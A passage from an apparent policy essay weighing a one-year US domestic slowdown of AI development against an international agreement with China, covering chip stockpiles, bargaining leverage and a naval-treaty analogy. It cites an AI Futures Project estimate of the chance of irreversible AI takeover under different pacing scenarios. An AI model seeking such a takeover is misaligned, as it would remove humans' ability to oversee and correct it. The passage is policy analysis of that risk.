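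A year may not be enough, even for people who want to use it. In an illustration by the AI Futures Project, a full-speed transition to far more capable AI carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and domestic regulation that keeps the United States ahead of China lowers this to about 40 per cent. The numbers are guesses, but they explain why the group values domestic pacing and still wants an international agreement, which could provide years or even decades.

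A long agreement would also build up a larger stock of unused chips, which developers could use for research if the agreement collapsed. For that reason, the group's international plan would let each side destroy the other's compute. A one-year domestic slowdown would leave much less capacity unused.

Opponents of a unilateral slowdown doubt that the United States could recover a lost lead. If Bessent is right that nothing else would matter once China pulled away, an American government that reacted a few months late would have no second chance. The AI Futures Project's answer depends on the United States measuring Chinese progress accurately and then lifting the limits, even though some officials and companies would be arguing to keep them.

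Going first could also weaken the American position in any later negotiation. Lifland thinks a domestic pause would help show China that the United States was serious, but a concession already made is hard to trade. Hughes offered to scrap American ships only if Britain and Japan scrapped theirs. The United States could keep some bargaining power by giving a domestic slowdown an end date and offering to extend it if China adopted a matching limit.
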